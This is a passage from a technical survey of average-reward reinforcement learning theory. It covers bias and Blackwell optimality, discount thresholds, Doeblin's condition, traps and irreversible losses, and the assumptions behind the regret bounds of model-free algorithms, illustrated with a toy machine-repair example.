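Gain is therefore a poor measure only of transient losses, and it is stricter than discounting about permanent ones. Suppose nobody can repair the machine (p = 0), and "fast" breaks it with probability b. Starting from "working", "always careful" has a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − γ), and "always fast" has 1/(1 − (1 − b)γ). "Always fast" has the larger total whenever γ < 1/(1 + 4b). For b = 0.001 that threshold is about 0.996, so an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers "always fast". It accepts a permanent breakdown after 1,000 steps on average in exchange for an extra 0.2 per step until then. But for every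 positive b, "always careful" has a gain of 0.8 and "always fast" has a gain of 0.

This strictness applies only to permanent losses. Let b be 0.1 again, and suppose the operator uses "fast" once and "careful" ever after. If p = 0, the expected gain falls to 0.72. If p is positive, the gain is 0.8, even when p is one in a billion and a breakage lasts a billion steps on average. For an operator who plans to use the machine for a million steps, p = 0 and p = one in a billion are practically the same.

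Assumptions that make the gain the same from every start state rule out the first case, so under them no finite number of mistakes can change the gain.

### What the bias adds

This creates a difficulty even for an algorithm designed only to maximise gain. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) points out that in an ergodic MDP, taking any single action and then following a policy π gives the same long-run average as following π from the start. The algorithm therefore has to compare actions by the costs incurred along the way, which the paper measures as the expected total cost in excess of the average. This quantity is the action-by-action version of the bias.

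The bias includes the losses that the gain leaves out. In the crate example, gentle unpacking gives up 0.8 reward per step for ten steps, so its bias from the start is −8. Tearing the crate open has a bias of −1,000.8. After any run of ten steps or more, the gentle operator therefore has 992.8 more total reward.

A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias from every state among all gain-optimal policies. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) presents the criterion as a supplement to gain, for policies that reach the same long-run average in different ways. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) uses an extreme case from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs, a two-state environment in which every stationary policy has gain −1. All of these policies are therefore gain-optimal, and only their bias distinguishes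 them.

Bias measures the reward an agent collects, so it can favour a policy that leaves the machine in worse condition. At p = 0.4, "always fast" and "always careful" both have gain 0.8. "Always careful" has bias 0 from "working" and −2 from "broken", and "always fast" has bias 0.4 and −1.6. "Always fast" is therefore bias-optimal, even though it leaves the machine broken a fifth of the time. It collects the extra 0.4 early on, while the machine is more likely to be working than it will be in the long run.

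Yu and Heidt use this relationship to approximate bias-optimal policies. They first estimate the optimal bias function h, then solve a second average-reward problem with reward −h, restricted to actions that are nearly optimal in the first problem. In the example at p = 0.4, using the bias of "always careful" for h, the reward in the second problem is 2 per step in "broken" and 0 in "working". "Always fast" then averages 0.4 per step and "always careful" averages 0, which reproduces the difference in bias.

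Bias optimality only breaks ties in gain. Suppose that tearing the crate open also made the machine earn 0.801 per step instead of 0.8. Destroying the instrument would then have the higher gain, so bias would not be considered, even though the extra 0.001 per step would take nearly a million steps to make up for the loss. The result would be the same if the instrument were worth a trillion.

### From gain to Blackwell optimality

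Gain and bias are the first two terms in an expansion of the discounted total. As γ approaches 1,

V_γ(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + a remainder that tends to 0.

Arthur Veinott used the full expansion in 1969 to define a ladder of criteria. A policy π* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if

lim inf (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ · [V_γ(s) under π* − V_γ(s) under π] ≥ 0 as γ → 1, for every policy π and state s.

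For n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, so only the gains remain and the criterion is gain optimality. For n = 0, the criterion is bias optimality. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines this directly as the requirement that the policy's shortfall from the best discounted value vanish as γ approaches 1.

With higher values of n, the criterion compares the timing of rewards. Suppose one policy earns a single reward of 1 immediately and another earns it one step later. They have the same gain and bias, but their discounted totals differ by 1 − γ, so the criterion with n = 1 selects the earlier reward. With n = 2, the criterion also distinguishes the reward sequence 1, 0, 1 from 0, 2, 0, which have the same total and average timing but discounted totals that differ by (1 − γ)².

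The strongest of these criteria is Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the discounted total from every state for all γ close enough to 1. This is equivalent to being n-discount optimal for every n, and every finite MDP has at least one such policy. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025), an (N − 2)-discount optimal policy in an MDP with N states is already Blackwell-optimal. Bias optimality is therefore enough in the two-state machine.

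Even a Blackwell-optimal policy would destroy the instrument for an extra 0.001 reward per step, since every Blackwell-optimal policy is also gain-optimal. An agent with γ = 0.999 would keep the instrument, because the total discounted value of the extra reward is only about 1.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

One way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy is to solve the discounted problem with γ very close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite MDP, with no condition on its chains, has a threshold above which this works. Each policy's discounted total is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the totals of two policies can cross only finitely many times, and the ranking stays fixed above the last crossing.

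For the machine with p < 0.4, the threshold is 1/(1.4 − p). It rises from 0.714 at p = 0, where the damage is permanent, to 0.909 at p = 0.3 and 0.999 at p = 0.399, and approaches 1 as the gains of the two policies become equal. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) gives an upper bound on the corresponding threshold for gain optimality, which depends on the smallest difference in gain between policies.

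It is not safe to raise γ until the answer stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct MDPs in which two policies take turns at being the only optimal one, over as many intervals of γ as desired. A planner therefore needs a bound in advance, and researchers have improved the general bound greatly since 2023. Consider an MDP with ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and transition probabilities that are multiples of one tenth. The 2023 bound guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy at about γ = 1 − 10⁻⁵⁵³. The bound of Gaubert and colleagues reduces the distance from 1 to 10⁻²⁹, and that of Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, to 5 × 10⁻¹³. In general, their result requires

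(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / (4 · W · Mᴺ⁻¹ · B),

where W is the largest absolute value of the integer rewards, M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and B is the number of ways to choose ⌊(N + 1)/2⌋ items from N + 1.

The exponential term Mᴺ⁻¹ is unavoidable in the worst case. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with an example that contains an irreversible event. Their example uses costs, but it can be restated with rewards as a trap. One action earns 0 and changes nothing. The other earns 2W − 1 each time, but it can start a run of N − 1 transitions, each with probability 1/M, that ends in a state yielding −1 forever. If any transition fails, the agent returns to the start. With N = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, an agent with γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸ still chooses the risky action, which is not gain-optimal.

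In deterministic MDPs, γ does not need to be nearly as close to 1. For ten states and rewards between −1 and 1, the same paper's bounds guarantee gain optimality at γ = 0.9985 and bias optimality at γ = 0.9993. A planner who needs only a gain within ε of the best can also use a smaller γ. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result that γ = 1 − ε/D is enough in a weakly communicating MDP (one without traps) with diameter D.

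*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that γ can also be too close to 1, because rounding errors in finite-precision arithmetic again hide differences between policies that a finer criterion would detect. At γ = 1 − 10⁻¹³, for example, the careful operator's discounted total is about 8 trillion. Double-precision numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so smaller differences in bias disappear.

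A learner faces a further problem because it must estimate the MDP from data. In the machine example, "always fast" is bias-optimal at p = 0.4, but "always careful" is the only optimal policy if p is slightly lower. No finite sample can establish that p is exactly 0.4. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) call gain optimality "often too asymptotic" and give an algorithm that handles such cases by treating near-ties as ties. Its tolerance shrinks as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of steps so far, and its probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0. But for every criterion on the ladder, including gain, a learner can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee its recommendation at any chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions. Boone and Tuynman also assume a communicating MDP, so that exploration cannot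 trap the learner.

### Regret and the choice of comparator

Regret is a running total, so it counts transient losses in full. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) measures the loss from each action by its Bellman gap, the expected total reward that the agent loses by taking the action once and then behaving optimally. On the machine with p < 0.4, the gap of "fast" is 0.08/p − 0.2. Using "fast" once therefore loses 7.8 at p = 0.01 and 799.8 at p = 0.0001, but doesn't change the gain in either case.

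However, theorems about regret usually concern how fast it grows. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) cites a lower bound of order √T on the expected regret of any algorithm over a broad class of MDPs. The paper's algorithm matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in unichain MDPs.

A fixed loss soon becomes small compared with such a bound. Suppose the algorithm causes one outage of 1,250 steps, and the careful operator loses 1,000 in reward. After a million steps, √T is also 1,000. After a trillion steps it is a million, which equals the loss from a thousand such outages. The loss remains part of the regret, but we can't tell from a bound of order √T whether the outage happened.

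With a trap, regret also depends on the policy and state used for comparison. At p = 0, an agent that always uses "fast" has ever-growing regret against the best gain from the original state. If the benchmark is instead the best gain from the agent's current state, the agent earns 1 per step against 0.8 until the machine breaks, which takes ten steps on average, and 0 against 0 afterwards. Its expected regret is −2, so it appears to have done better than optimal even though it destroyed the machine.

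The finer criteria do not remove this problem if they are applied only from the current state. Every policy has gain 0 and bias 0 in "broken", so anything the agent does there is Blackwell-optimal from then on. The criteria count the fall into "broken" only when they are also applied to the state before it, where they require "careful". E3's worst-start benchmark does not count the fall either. In a unichain MDP, the best gain is the same from every state, so the two comparisons give the same regret.

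## Uniform ergodicity, Doeblin's condition and traps

Proofs about finitely many steps need a rate at which the start state stops mattering, and knowing that a policy has the same gain from every start state does not provide one. The usual assumption is that the policy's Markov chain is uniformly ergodic, meaning that its state distribution converges to the stationary one at a geometric rate that is the same from every start state. Ortner (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, writes this as a bound of L·θⁿ on the total variation distance after n steps, with L finite and θ below 1. "Uniform" here refers to start states, not policies.

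### Doeblin's condition

A standard route to such a rate is a condition due to the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin. It asks for a number of steps m, a share β > 0 and one probability distribution ν such that

Pᵐ(s, s′) ≥ β · ν(s′) for all states s and s′,

where Pᵐ(s, s′) is the probability that a chain now in s will be in s′ after m steps. So at least a share β of the distribution after m steps is the same wherever the chain started. The remainder, R(s, ·), may depend on s:

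Pᵐ(s, ·) = β · ν + (1 − β) · R(s, ·).

Because of this split, one can simulate the chain by flipping a coin every m steps that lands heads with probability β. If it lands heads, one draws the state m steps ahead from ν, regardless of the current state s, and otherwise from R(s, ·). One then draws the states in between from their conditional distribution given both endpoints. The resulting chain has exactly the same distribution as the original. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning for Mixing Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, adapt this construction, known as the split chain, to reinforcement learning. They credit it to Athreya and Ney (1978) and, independently, Nummelin (1978).

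Geometric convergence follows by a coupling argument, which compares two copies of the chain. Start one copy in any state s and draw the other's start from the stationary distribution, so that it has the stationary distribution at every later time too. Use the same coin for both. On the first heads, give both copies the same draw from ν, and let them move together from then on. The distributions of the two copies can differ by no more than the probability that the copies have not yet met. After n steps there have been ⌊n/m⌋ flips, so the total variation distance from the stationary distribution is at most

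(1 − β)^⌊n/m⌋.

(Wang and colleagues quote the bound with an extra factor of 2 and, by a slip, with a minus sign in the exponent.)

Under the "always fast" policy with repair probability p = 0.2, a working machine stays "working" with probability 0.9 and becomes "broken" with probability 0.1. From "broken", the probabilities of moving to "working" and staying "broken" are 0.2 and 0.8. From either state, the next state is "working" with probability at least 0.2 and "broken" with probability at least 0.1, so the condition holds with m = 1, β = 0.3 and ν = (2/3, 1/3). The bound is 0.7ⁿ, or 0.028 after ten steps. When the machine starts "broken", the true distance is two thirds of the bound, or 0.019 after ten steps.

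Some chains satisfy the condition only with m > 1. Suppose the operator is always careful and a repair always takes two steps, with a state "in repair" between "broken" and "working". After one step, a machine that started out working is still working and one that started out broken is in repair, so the two distributions share no state and the condition fails with m = 1. After two steps the machine is working whatever its first state was, so the condition holds with m = 2 and β = 1.

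Other chains fail the condition for every m. If a chain alternates between states A and B, a run started in A and a run started in B are never in the same state at the same time. If a chain has two recurrent classes, a run started in one never reaches the other. Periodicity and multiple recurrent classes are the only obstacles for a finite chain. If a finite chain has a single recurrent class and that class is aperiodic, then for any recurrent state z and large enough m, the chain has a positive probability of being in z exactly m steps after any start. The smallest of these probabilities over all starting states can serve as β, with ν concentrated on z.

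Wang and colleagues cite Meyn and Tweedie's textbook on Markov chains for the theorem that Doeblin's condition and uniform ergodicity are equivalent. The theorem also implies that a chain that converges at the same speed from every start state converges geometrically.

The coin shows heads after m/β steps on average. Wang and colleagues call the smallest value of m/β over all valid choices the minorization time. They prove that it is at most 22 times the mixing time, and that the mixing time is at most log 16 ≈ 2.8 times the minorization time. For "always fast" at p = 0.2, the minorization time is 3.3 steps and the mixing time is 3. In some systems the minorization time is easier to bound than the mixing time. For example, a queue empties and starts afresh whenever there is a long enough gap between arrivals, so the frequency of long gaps gives a bound.

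### One policy, each policy, or all policies together

An MDP has a different chain for each policy, so the condition comes in three strengths.

Wang and colleagues begin with the weakest version of the assumption, which requires only that some optimal policy have a uniformly ergodic chain. The machine whose operator must order repairs satisfies this version when p is positive, since ordering every repair and working carefully is optimal for small p. The policy of working carefully and never ordering a repair still has two recurrent classes.

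In the middle version, every policy meets the condition, but each may have its own m, β and ν. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2023) uses this version, and Ortner's assumption is equivalent to it. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them has the longest mixing time. Many sample bounds depend on this maximum, called the uniform mixing time.

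There are infinitely many randomised policies, so a maximum over them needs another argument, which Arda and Eryilmaz supply for ergodic MDPs. If the distance between a policy's chain and its stationary distribution is strictly less than 1/4 after k steps, the same holds for all sufficiently similar policies. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods of similar policies cover the whole set, and the largest k among them works for every policy. The argument proves that a bound exists but does not give its value.

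It also requires every policy in the set to mix, including those that never use some action. On the machine with p = 0 and q = 0 (no repair, and no breakage under "careful"), consider policies that use "fast" with probability x. For every x > 0 the chain ends in "broken" and meets Doeblin's condition with β = 0.1x. At x = 0.01 the mixing time is 1,386 steps. As x falls toward 0 the mixing time grows without limit, so no single bound covers every policy with x > 0, and at x = 0 the mixing time does not exist.

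The middle version still holds under small errors in the transition probabilities. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers all transition models within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of a nominal model. If the divergence is small enough, the largest minorization time over all policies at most doubles. The allowed divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/m².

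The strongest version requires the same m, β and ν for every policy. Arda and Eryilmaz give the one-step form, P(s′ | s, a) ≥ β · ν(s′) for every state and action. With probability β, the next state is then drawn from ν regardless of the current state and action, even if the agent changes its policy at every step. The mixing time of every policy is at most log 4 / log(1/(1 − β)), rounded up. On the machine with p = 0.2 and q = 0, every action in every state leads to "working" with probability at least 0.2. So β = 0.2 and the bound is 7 steps, which equals the mixing time of "always careful".

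The middle version does not imply the strongest. Suppose an agent moves among three rooms. In each room, its policy picks one of the other two as the target, and at each step the agent moves there with probability one half and otherwise stays put. Each recurrent class contains at least two rooms, because the agent can leave any room, so every policy has only one such class and meets Doeblin's condition. But a policy that shuttles between rooms 1 and 2 never enters room 3, so its ν must give room 3 probability 0. Other policies force the same for room 1 or room 2. A ν common to all policies would have to give every room probability 0, so no such ν exists for any m.

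### Why these conditions exclude traps

Every version that covers all policies implies that each policy has a single recurrent class. Deciding whether a given MDP has this property is NP-hard in general, but the property's consequence for traps has a short proof.

**Proposition.** If every policy of a finite MDP has a single recurrent class, then every closed set C (a set that no action can leave) contains the recurrent class of every policy.

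*Proof.* Under any policy, a chain started in C never leaves C. A finite chain enters a recurrent class with probability 1, so C contains a recurrent class of the policy, and this is the policy's only recurrent class.

No policy can therefore stay out of C forever, because a chain that starts outside C ends up in the policy's recurrent class, which lies inside C. Switching between policies cannot keep the chain out either. If any behaviour had a positive chance of avoiding C forever, some fixed policy would too, and the proposition rules that out.

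The policy's gain is its average reward over the recurrent class, so it is the same whether the agent starts inside or outside C. The best gain over all policies is therefore also the same, and C is not a trap. An MDP of this kind either has no closed set smaller than the whole state space, or has only closed sets that the agent is certain to enter. Either way, no choice can permanently lower the attainable gain.

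The proof does not use m, β or ν, and cycles do not affect it. The rate matters for finite-time bounds, but the single recurrent class alone rules out traps.

The weakly communicating condition excludes traps in a similar way, because under it any closed set contains all the states that can reach one another. The agent eventually enters this communicating set from any starting state, and can then reach the states with the best long-run rewards.

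But weak communication guarantees only that the *optimal* gain is the same from every start state. A poor policy can keep the agent in a bad part of the communicating set forever, as when the operator never orders a repair. The gain of that policy depends on the start state, and, as Wang and colleagues note in their average-reward paper, the uniform mixing time is then infinite. The agent can still leave the bad part by changing its policy, whereas no policy lets it leave a trap.

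Even the one-policy version can exclude traps. If a policy achieves the best gain from every state and has a single recurrent class, then the best gain is the same for all states. The one-policy version does not exclude traps if the policy is only optimal under discounting. At p = 0 and q = 0 with γ = 0.7, "always fast" is the discounted-optimal policy, and it meets Doeblin's condition with β = 0.1 because its chain soon gets stuck in the trap, "broken".

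None of these conditions is necessary for an MDP to be free of traps. Suppose an operator must choose permanently between two workshops. The workshops form two separate closed sets, so the MDP is not even weakly communicating, but neither is a trap because both earn 0.8 per step.

### What the machine shows

The table applies the strongest version, with m = 1, to four variants of the machine.

| p | q | Common β | Common ν | Best gain | Trap |
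|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | mostly "working" | 0.76 | none |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | all on "working" | 0.8 | none |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | all on "broken" | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | no valid β | no valid ν | 0.8 from "working", 0 from "broken" | "broken" |

In the last row, the condition fails only because "always careful", the one policy that preserves the machine, has two recurrent classes. Every other policy ends in "broken" and mixes.

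In the third row, every policy ends in "broken" with gain 0, and the MDP meets the strongest version of Doeblin's condition. Starting from "working", "always careful" earns a total of 80 before the machine breaks, and "always fast" earns 10. Both have gain 0, so a guarantee about gain does not distinguish them. The same holds if q is one in a billion, although the careful operator's machine then lasts a billion steps on average. Any positive q, however small, removes the trap in the last row.

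So the assumption permits losses that every policy eventually suffers, even if some policies suffer them much sooner than others. It also permits one-way transitions that leave the gain unchanged. In the example of the crate with the irreplaceable instrument, Doeblin's condition holds for both policies with β = 1, but m is 10 for gentle unpacking and 1 for tearing the crate open, so the policy that destroys the instrument has the better constant. The condition does not involve rewards, so it places no limit on the value of what the agent can destroy.

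A one-way transition to a better state is compatible with the unichain condition only if no policy can avoid it forever. Bartlett and Tewari's example fails the condition because the agent can stay in the lower state instead of moving to the upper one. If staying led to the upper state with even a small probability, every policy would end up there and the condition would hold.

### Criticism of the assumption

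Moldovan and Abbeel complained in 2012 that authors present ergodicity as "a harmless technical assumption" although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They use "ergodic" to mean communicating, and informally describe such MDPs as environments where an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A robot helicopter learning to fly violates this assumption because it cannot recover on its own from a crash.

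Their safety requirement is a minimum probability of being able to return home. Assuming ergodicity makes this requirement redundant, because every policy in an ergodic MDP meets it.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that having a way back is not enough if the agent doesn't know which way to take. In one of their examples, the agent is unsure which of two worlds it is in, and the way back is different in each. Within a communicating MDP, this kind of ignorance never traps the agent, because it can also recover from a wrong guess.

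Later work on safe exploration took up this constraint, which the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes as a restriction to policies that keep the MDP ergodic. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tries only state–action pairs already known to be safe. It checks separately whether the agent can get back, which requires less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

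Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the criticism more bluntly in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, writing that in an ergodic MDP there is "no such thing as real danger", since the agent can recover from every mistake. This is accurate for the gain but too strong for total reward, because recovery may take a billion steps and a destroyed instrument cannot be restored.

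The aims that theorists state for their work suggest a reply. Ortner describes regret bounds as addressing how difficult it is to learn optimal behaviour in an unknown MDP. Setting ruin aside makes that difficulty measurable. By a concentration inequality that Ortner applies to uniformly ergodic chains, a policy's expected reward per step, averaged over the states it visits in n steps, lies within

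√(9 · t_mix · log(2/δ) / (2n))

of its gain with probability at least 1 − δ, where t_mix is the mixing time. A run of n steps is therefore worth roughly n/t_mix independent samples. For "always fast" at p = 0.2, where t_mix = 3, the error after 10,000 steps is at most 0.071 with 95 per cent probability. If the mixing time were 300 steps, the same accuracy would take a million steps.

Wang and colleagues add a practical motivation. In many operations research applications, such as queueing, a viable policy has to be stable, so its chain settles into a steady state from any start. This supports an assumption about viable policies, but the uniform version also covers policies that are not viable, and the motivation does not apply to those.

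The strength of this reply depends on how the learner gets its data. With a simulator, mixing affects only how fast it learns. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn's 2026 revision of their discounted paper, retitled *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, drops every condition on the chains from its main theorem. The leading term in the number of samples is proportional to the span of the optimal discounted values, which is finite in any finite MDP with bounded rewards. On the machine with q = 0 and γ = 0.99, that span is 3.8 at p = 0.2 and 80 at p = 0, so the trap multiplies the leading term by about 21 but does not prevent learning.

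On a single stream of experience, the assumption also determines whether a guarantee is possible. A learner that cannot tell the safe machine from the dangerous one has no strategy with low regret on both. Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, as judged from wherever the agent then finds itself. They assume that no sequence of actions gives the agent close to the maximum reward forever. To become optimal in every such environment, the agent has to keep trying everything. As a result, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. In particular, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, which is their term for being so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

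They accept that these negative results "in one sense justify the ergodicity assumption", because the prospects without it are so bleak, but they object to using algorithms designed under the assumption in environments where it does not hold. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one built for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically because its design ignores the possibility of catastrophe. E3 and R-MAX are examples, since their exploration breaks the machine at p = 0.

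Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor who knows something about which actions are dangerous. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability of a handover falls to 0 over time. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, but it does not require that the agent can recover from every mistake.

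## Uniform mixing in model-free average-reward algorithms

E3 and R-MAX estimate every transition probability and plan with the resulting model. A model-free algorithm instead learns a policy or a table of action values directly. This saves memory and computation and makes the algorithm easier to extend to problems with too many states to list. For average reward, however, guarantees came late, and in 2019 Wei and colleagues knew of only one model-free algorithm with a useful regret bound. Its proof assumed that all policies mix at a common rate, as did the proof for the faster of their own two algorithms.

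### What a discount factor provides

An action value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known model-free algorithm, improves this estimate after each step by moving it towards

r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that came next. If γ is below 1, a proof can rely on two facts. Updating every entry at once, with exact expectations, shrinks the largest difference between any two tables of estimates by at least the factor γ, so initial errors die out. And with rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

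Neither holds at γ = 1. If one table exceeds another by 5 in every entry, the difference is still 5 after the update, so the update is not a contraction in any norm. The entries also grow, because once the differences between them are right, each full update adds the best gain to every entry. On the machine, this gain is 0.8 whenever careful work is optimal.

A constant added to every entry does not change which action looks best, so an algorithm can subtract it. Differences between states matter more. On the machine with p = 0, the best value in "working" rises by 0.8 per update while the value in "broken" stays at 0, so the gap grows without bound. If p is positive but below 0.4, the gap levels off at 0.8/p.

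A mixing time limits such gaps for every policy. Wei and colleagues define t_mix as the longest time any policy needs to bring the summed absolute difference between its state distribution and its stationary distribution down to 1/4. The value of a state relative to the gain is the sum over time of the expected reward minus the gain, and each term is at most this difference in absolute value. The difference never exceeds 2, so the first 2·t_mix steps contribute at most 4·t_mix. After that, the bound on the difference halves every t_mix steps, so the later steps together contribute at most t_mix. The value of a state therefore lies between −5·t_mix and 5·t_mix. This bound replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the proofs below.

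### A learner in every state

These algorithms share a design that comes from *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009). The learner in that paper knows the transition probabilities, but an adversary may change the reward function at every step, and the learner sees each reward function only afterwards. With S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic policies, too many to compare one by one, so Even-Dar and colleagues place a small learning algorithm in each state. It chooses among the A actions there and receives the current policy's action values as its rewards.

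An identity for the difference in gain between two policies justifies this:

g_π′ − g_π = Σ_s d_π′(s) · Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] · q_π(s, a).

Here q_π(s, a) is the action value relative to the gain, and d_π′ is the stationary distribution of π′. If we measure regret against π′, the weights d_π′(s) stay fixed while the learner's policy π changes. If the algorithm loses little in each state compared with the choices of π′, its policy loses little gain overall.

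The action values in one state depend on what the algorithms in all other states are doing, so each algorithm has to cope with rewards that keep changing. Its own choices must also change slowly enough for the state distribution to keep up. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore assume that there is a number τ such that, for all policies π and all state distributions d and d′,

‖dP_π − d′P_π‖₁ ≤ e^(−1/τ) · ‖d − d′‖₁,

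where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A single step of any policy must bring any two distributions closer by a fixed factor. Action values are then at most 3τ, and the regret bound depends on τ and the logarithm of A but not on the number of states.

They derive this condition from the unichain assumption, which does not imply it. A chain that alternates between two states has a single recurrent class but violates the condition. The machine whose repair always takes two steps also violates it, since its chain is aperiodic but meets Doeblin's condition only with m = 2. For MDPs in which τ is unreasonably large, they suggest in a footnote competing only with policies that mix within a chosen time, as Kearns and Singh did.

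Neu, György and colleagues later studied a learner that knows the transition probabilities but sees only the rewards it receives. Wei and colleagues give its regret as √(t_mix³ · t_hit · A · T), up to logarithmic factors. The constant t_hit, which MDP-OOMD also uses, is the largest value of 1/d_π(s) over all policies and states. Although it is called the "hitting time", it is the longest average time that any policy takes to return to a state.

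*POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to know the transitions. The algorithm runs one policy for a phase of n steps, estimates its action values from the data, and then switches to a policy that favours actions whose estimated values, summed over all past phases, are good. The analysis assumes that the states form a single recurrent class under every policy. It also assumes that there is a κ > 0 such that one step of any policy multiplies the distance between any distribution over state–action pairs and that policy's stationary distribution by at most e^(−1/κ).

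The regret of POLITEX grows as T^(3/4) because of how the phase length n is chosen. Estimating values from n steps leaves an error of order 1/√n, which adds about T/√n to the regret over the whole run. Within each phase, actual losses deviate from their long-run average by about κ√n, which adds up to κT/√n over T/n phases. The learners in the states get only T/n rounds of feedback, and each round governs n steps, so their regret is of order n·√(T/n) = √(nT). The first two terms shrink as n grows, while the third increases, and setting n = √T makes all three of order T^(3/4). If the value estimates use features that cannot represent the true values exactly, the regret also includes a term proportional to T.

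### MDP-OOMD step by step

MDP-OOMD, by Wei and colleagues, reduces the rate to √T for ergodic MDPs with a table of states. The name combines the MDP with optimistic online mirror descent, the method by which the learner in each state updates its choices. The learners solve bandit problems, in which one sees the result only of the action one took. Let L = 4 · t_mix · log₂T. The algorithm then works as follows:

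1. At the start of an episode, the learner in each state gives a probability for each action. Together these form a policy, which the agent follows for B steps.
2. Afterwards the algorithm searches the record for visits to each state s. From a visit it adds up the rewards of that step and the next L steps. It divides the total by the probability of the action the agent took and credits the result to that action. The other actions get 0.
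3. It resumes the search 2L steps after that visit, which leaves a gap of about L steps between windows.
4. It averages the results from all windows and passes them to the learner in s, which updates its probabilities.

After L steps, the state distribution differs from the stationary one by at most 2/T⁴, regardless of the starting state and action. The expected total reward in a window that starts in state s with action a is therefore q_π(s, a) + L·g_π, with an error of at most 1/T³. The term L·g_π is the same for all actions, so it does not affect the comparison between them. In the discounted setting, one can cut off the sum after a few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps because later rewards carry little weight. In the average-reward setting, later rewards carry full weight, but one can still cut off the sum because the first action has almost no effect on them.

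The gap makes the windows nearly independent. Without it, the state at the end of one window would influence the next. However, the number of windows in an episode is random and depends on the same events as the rewards. Wei and colleagues handle this by constructing an imaginary process in which the average is almost unbiased and showing that the average has nearly the same expectation in the real process.

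The episode length B depends on t_hit because the agent must have time to visit every state. If we check the agent's state only every L steps, each check finds it in s with probability at least ¾·d_π(s), regardless of what happened before. The probability of missing s in k checks is therefore at most (1 − ¾·d_π(s))ᵏ, which becomes negligible when B is of order t_mix · t_hit, times logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs no further exploration of states, because every policy in an ergodic MDP eventually visits every state.

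These lengths are large even in small problems. With t_mix = 10 and T = 1,000,000, a window covers about 800 steps. If t_hit = 50, this argument requires about 730,000 steps to bring the chance of missing a state below one in a million. The agent returns to the rarest state every 50 steps on average, so most of that length comes from the proof method.

The expected regret is of order

√(t_mix³ · ρ · A · T),

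up to logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly with T. The constant ρ is the maximum over policies π of Σ_s d*(s)/d_π(s), where d* is the stationary distribution of the optimal policy. It is a distribution-mismatch coefficient, and it lies between S and t_hit. The bound contains ρ instead of Neu and colleagues' t_hit because each learner predicts that its next estimate will equal the last one, and only errors in this prediction add to its regret.

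The cube of t_mix comes from the variance of the estimates. A window's total can be as large as L + 1, so its variance can be of order L². Each window and its gap take up 2L steps, so the number of windows in an episode is proportional to 1/L, and the variance of their average can be of order L³. To keep the bound on regret per step constant, T must grow in proportion to t_mix³, so a tenfold increase in the mixing time requires a thousand times as many steps, even if ρ stays the same.

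The algorithm needs t_mix and t_hit as inputs because they set L and B, and it does not use E3's guess-and-increase method. An input that is too small can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose "fast" breaks the machine with probability 0.001, repair also has probability 0.001 per step, and careful work hardly ever breaks anything. Using "fast" once gains 0.2 and loses 0.001 × 800 = 0.8 on average, so it is the worse choice. The true t_mix is about 2,080 steps. A window of only 100 steps contains at most 80 of the 800 lost after a breakage, so the average loss in the window is at most 0.08 and "fast" looks better. Ganesh and Aggarwal object to this class of methods partly because mixing and hitting times are typically unknown in practice.

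### One-step contraction in regularised policy iteration

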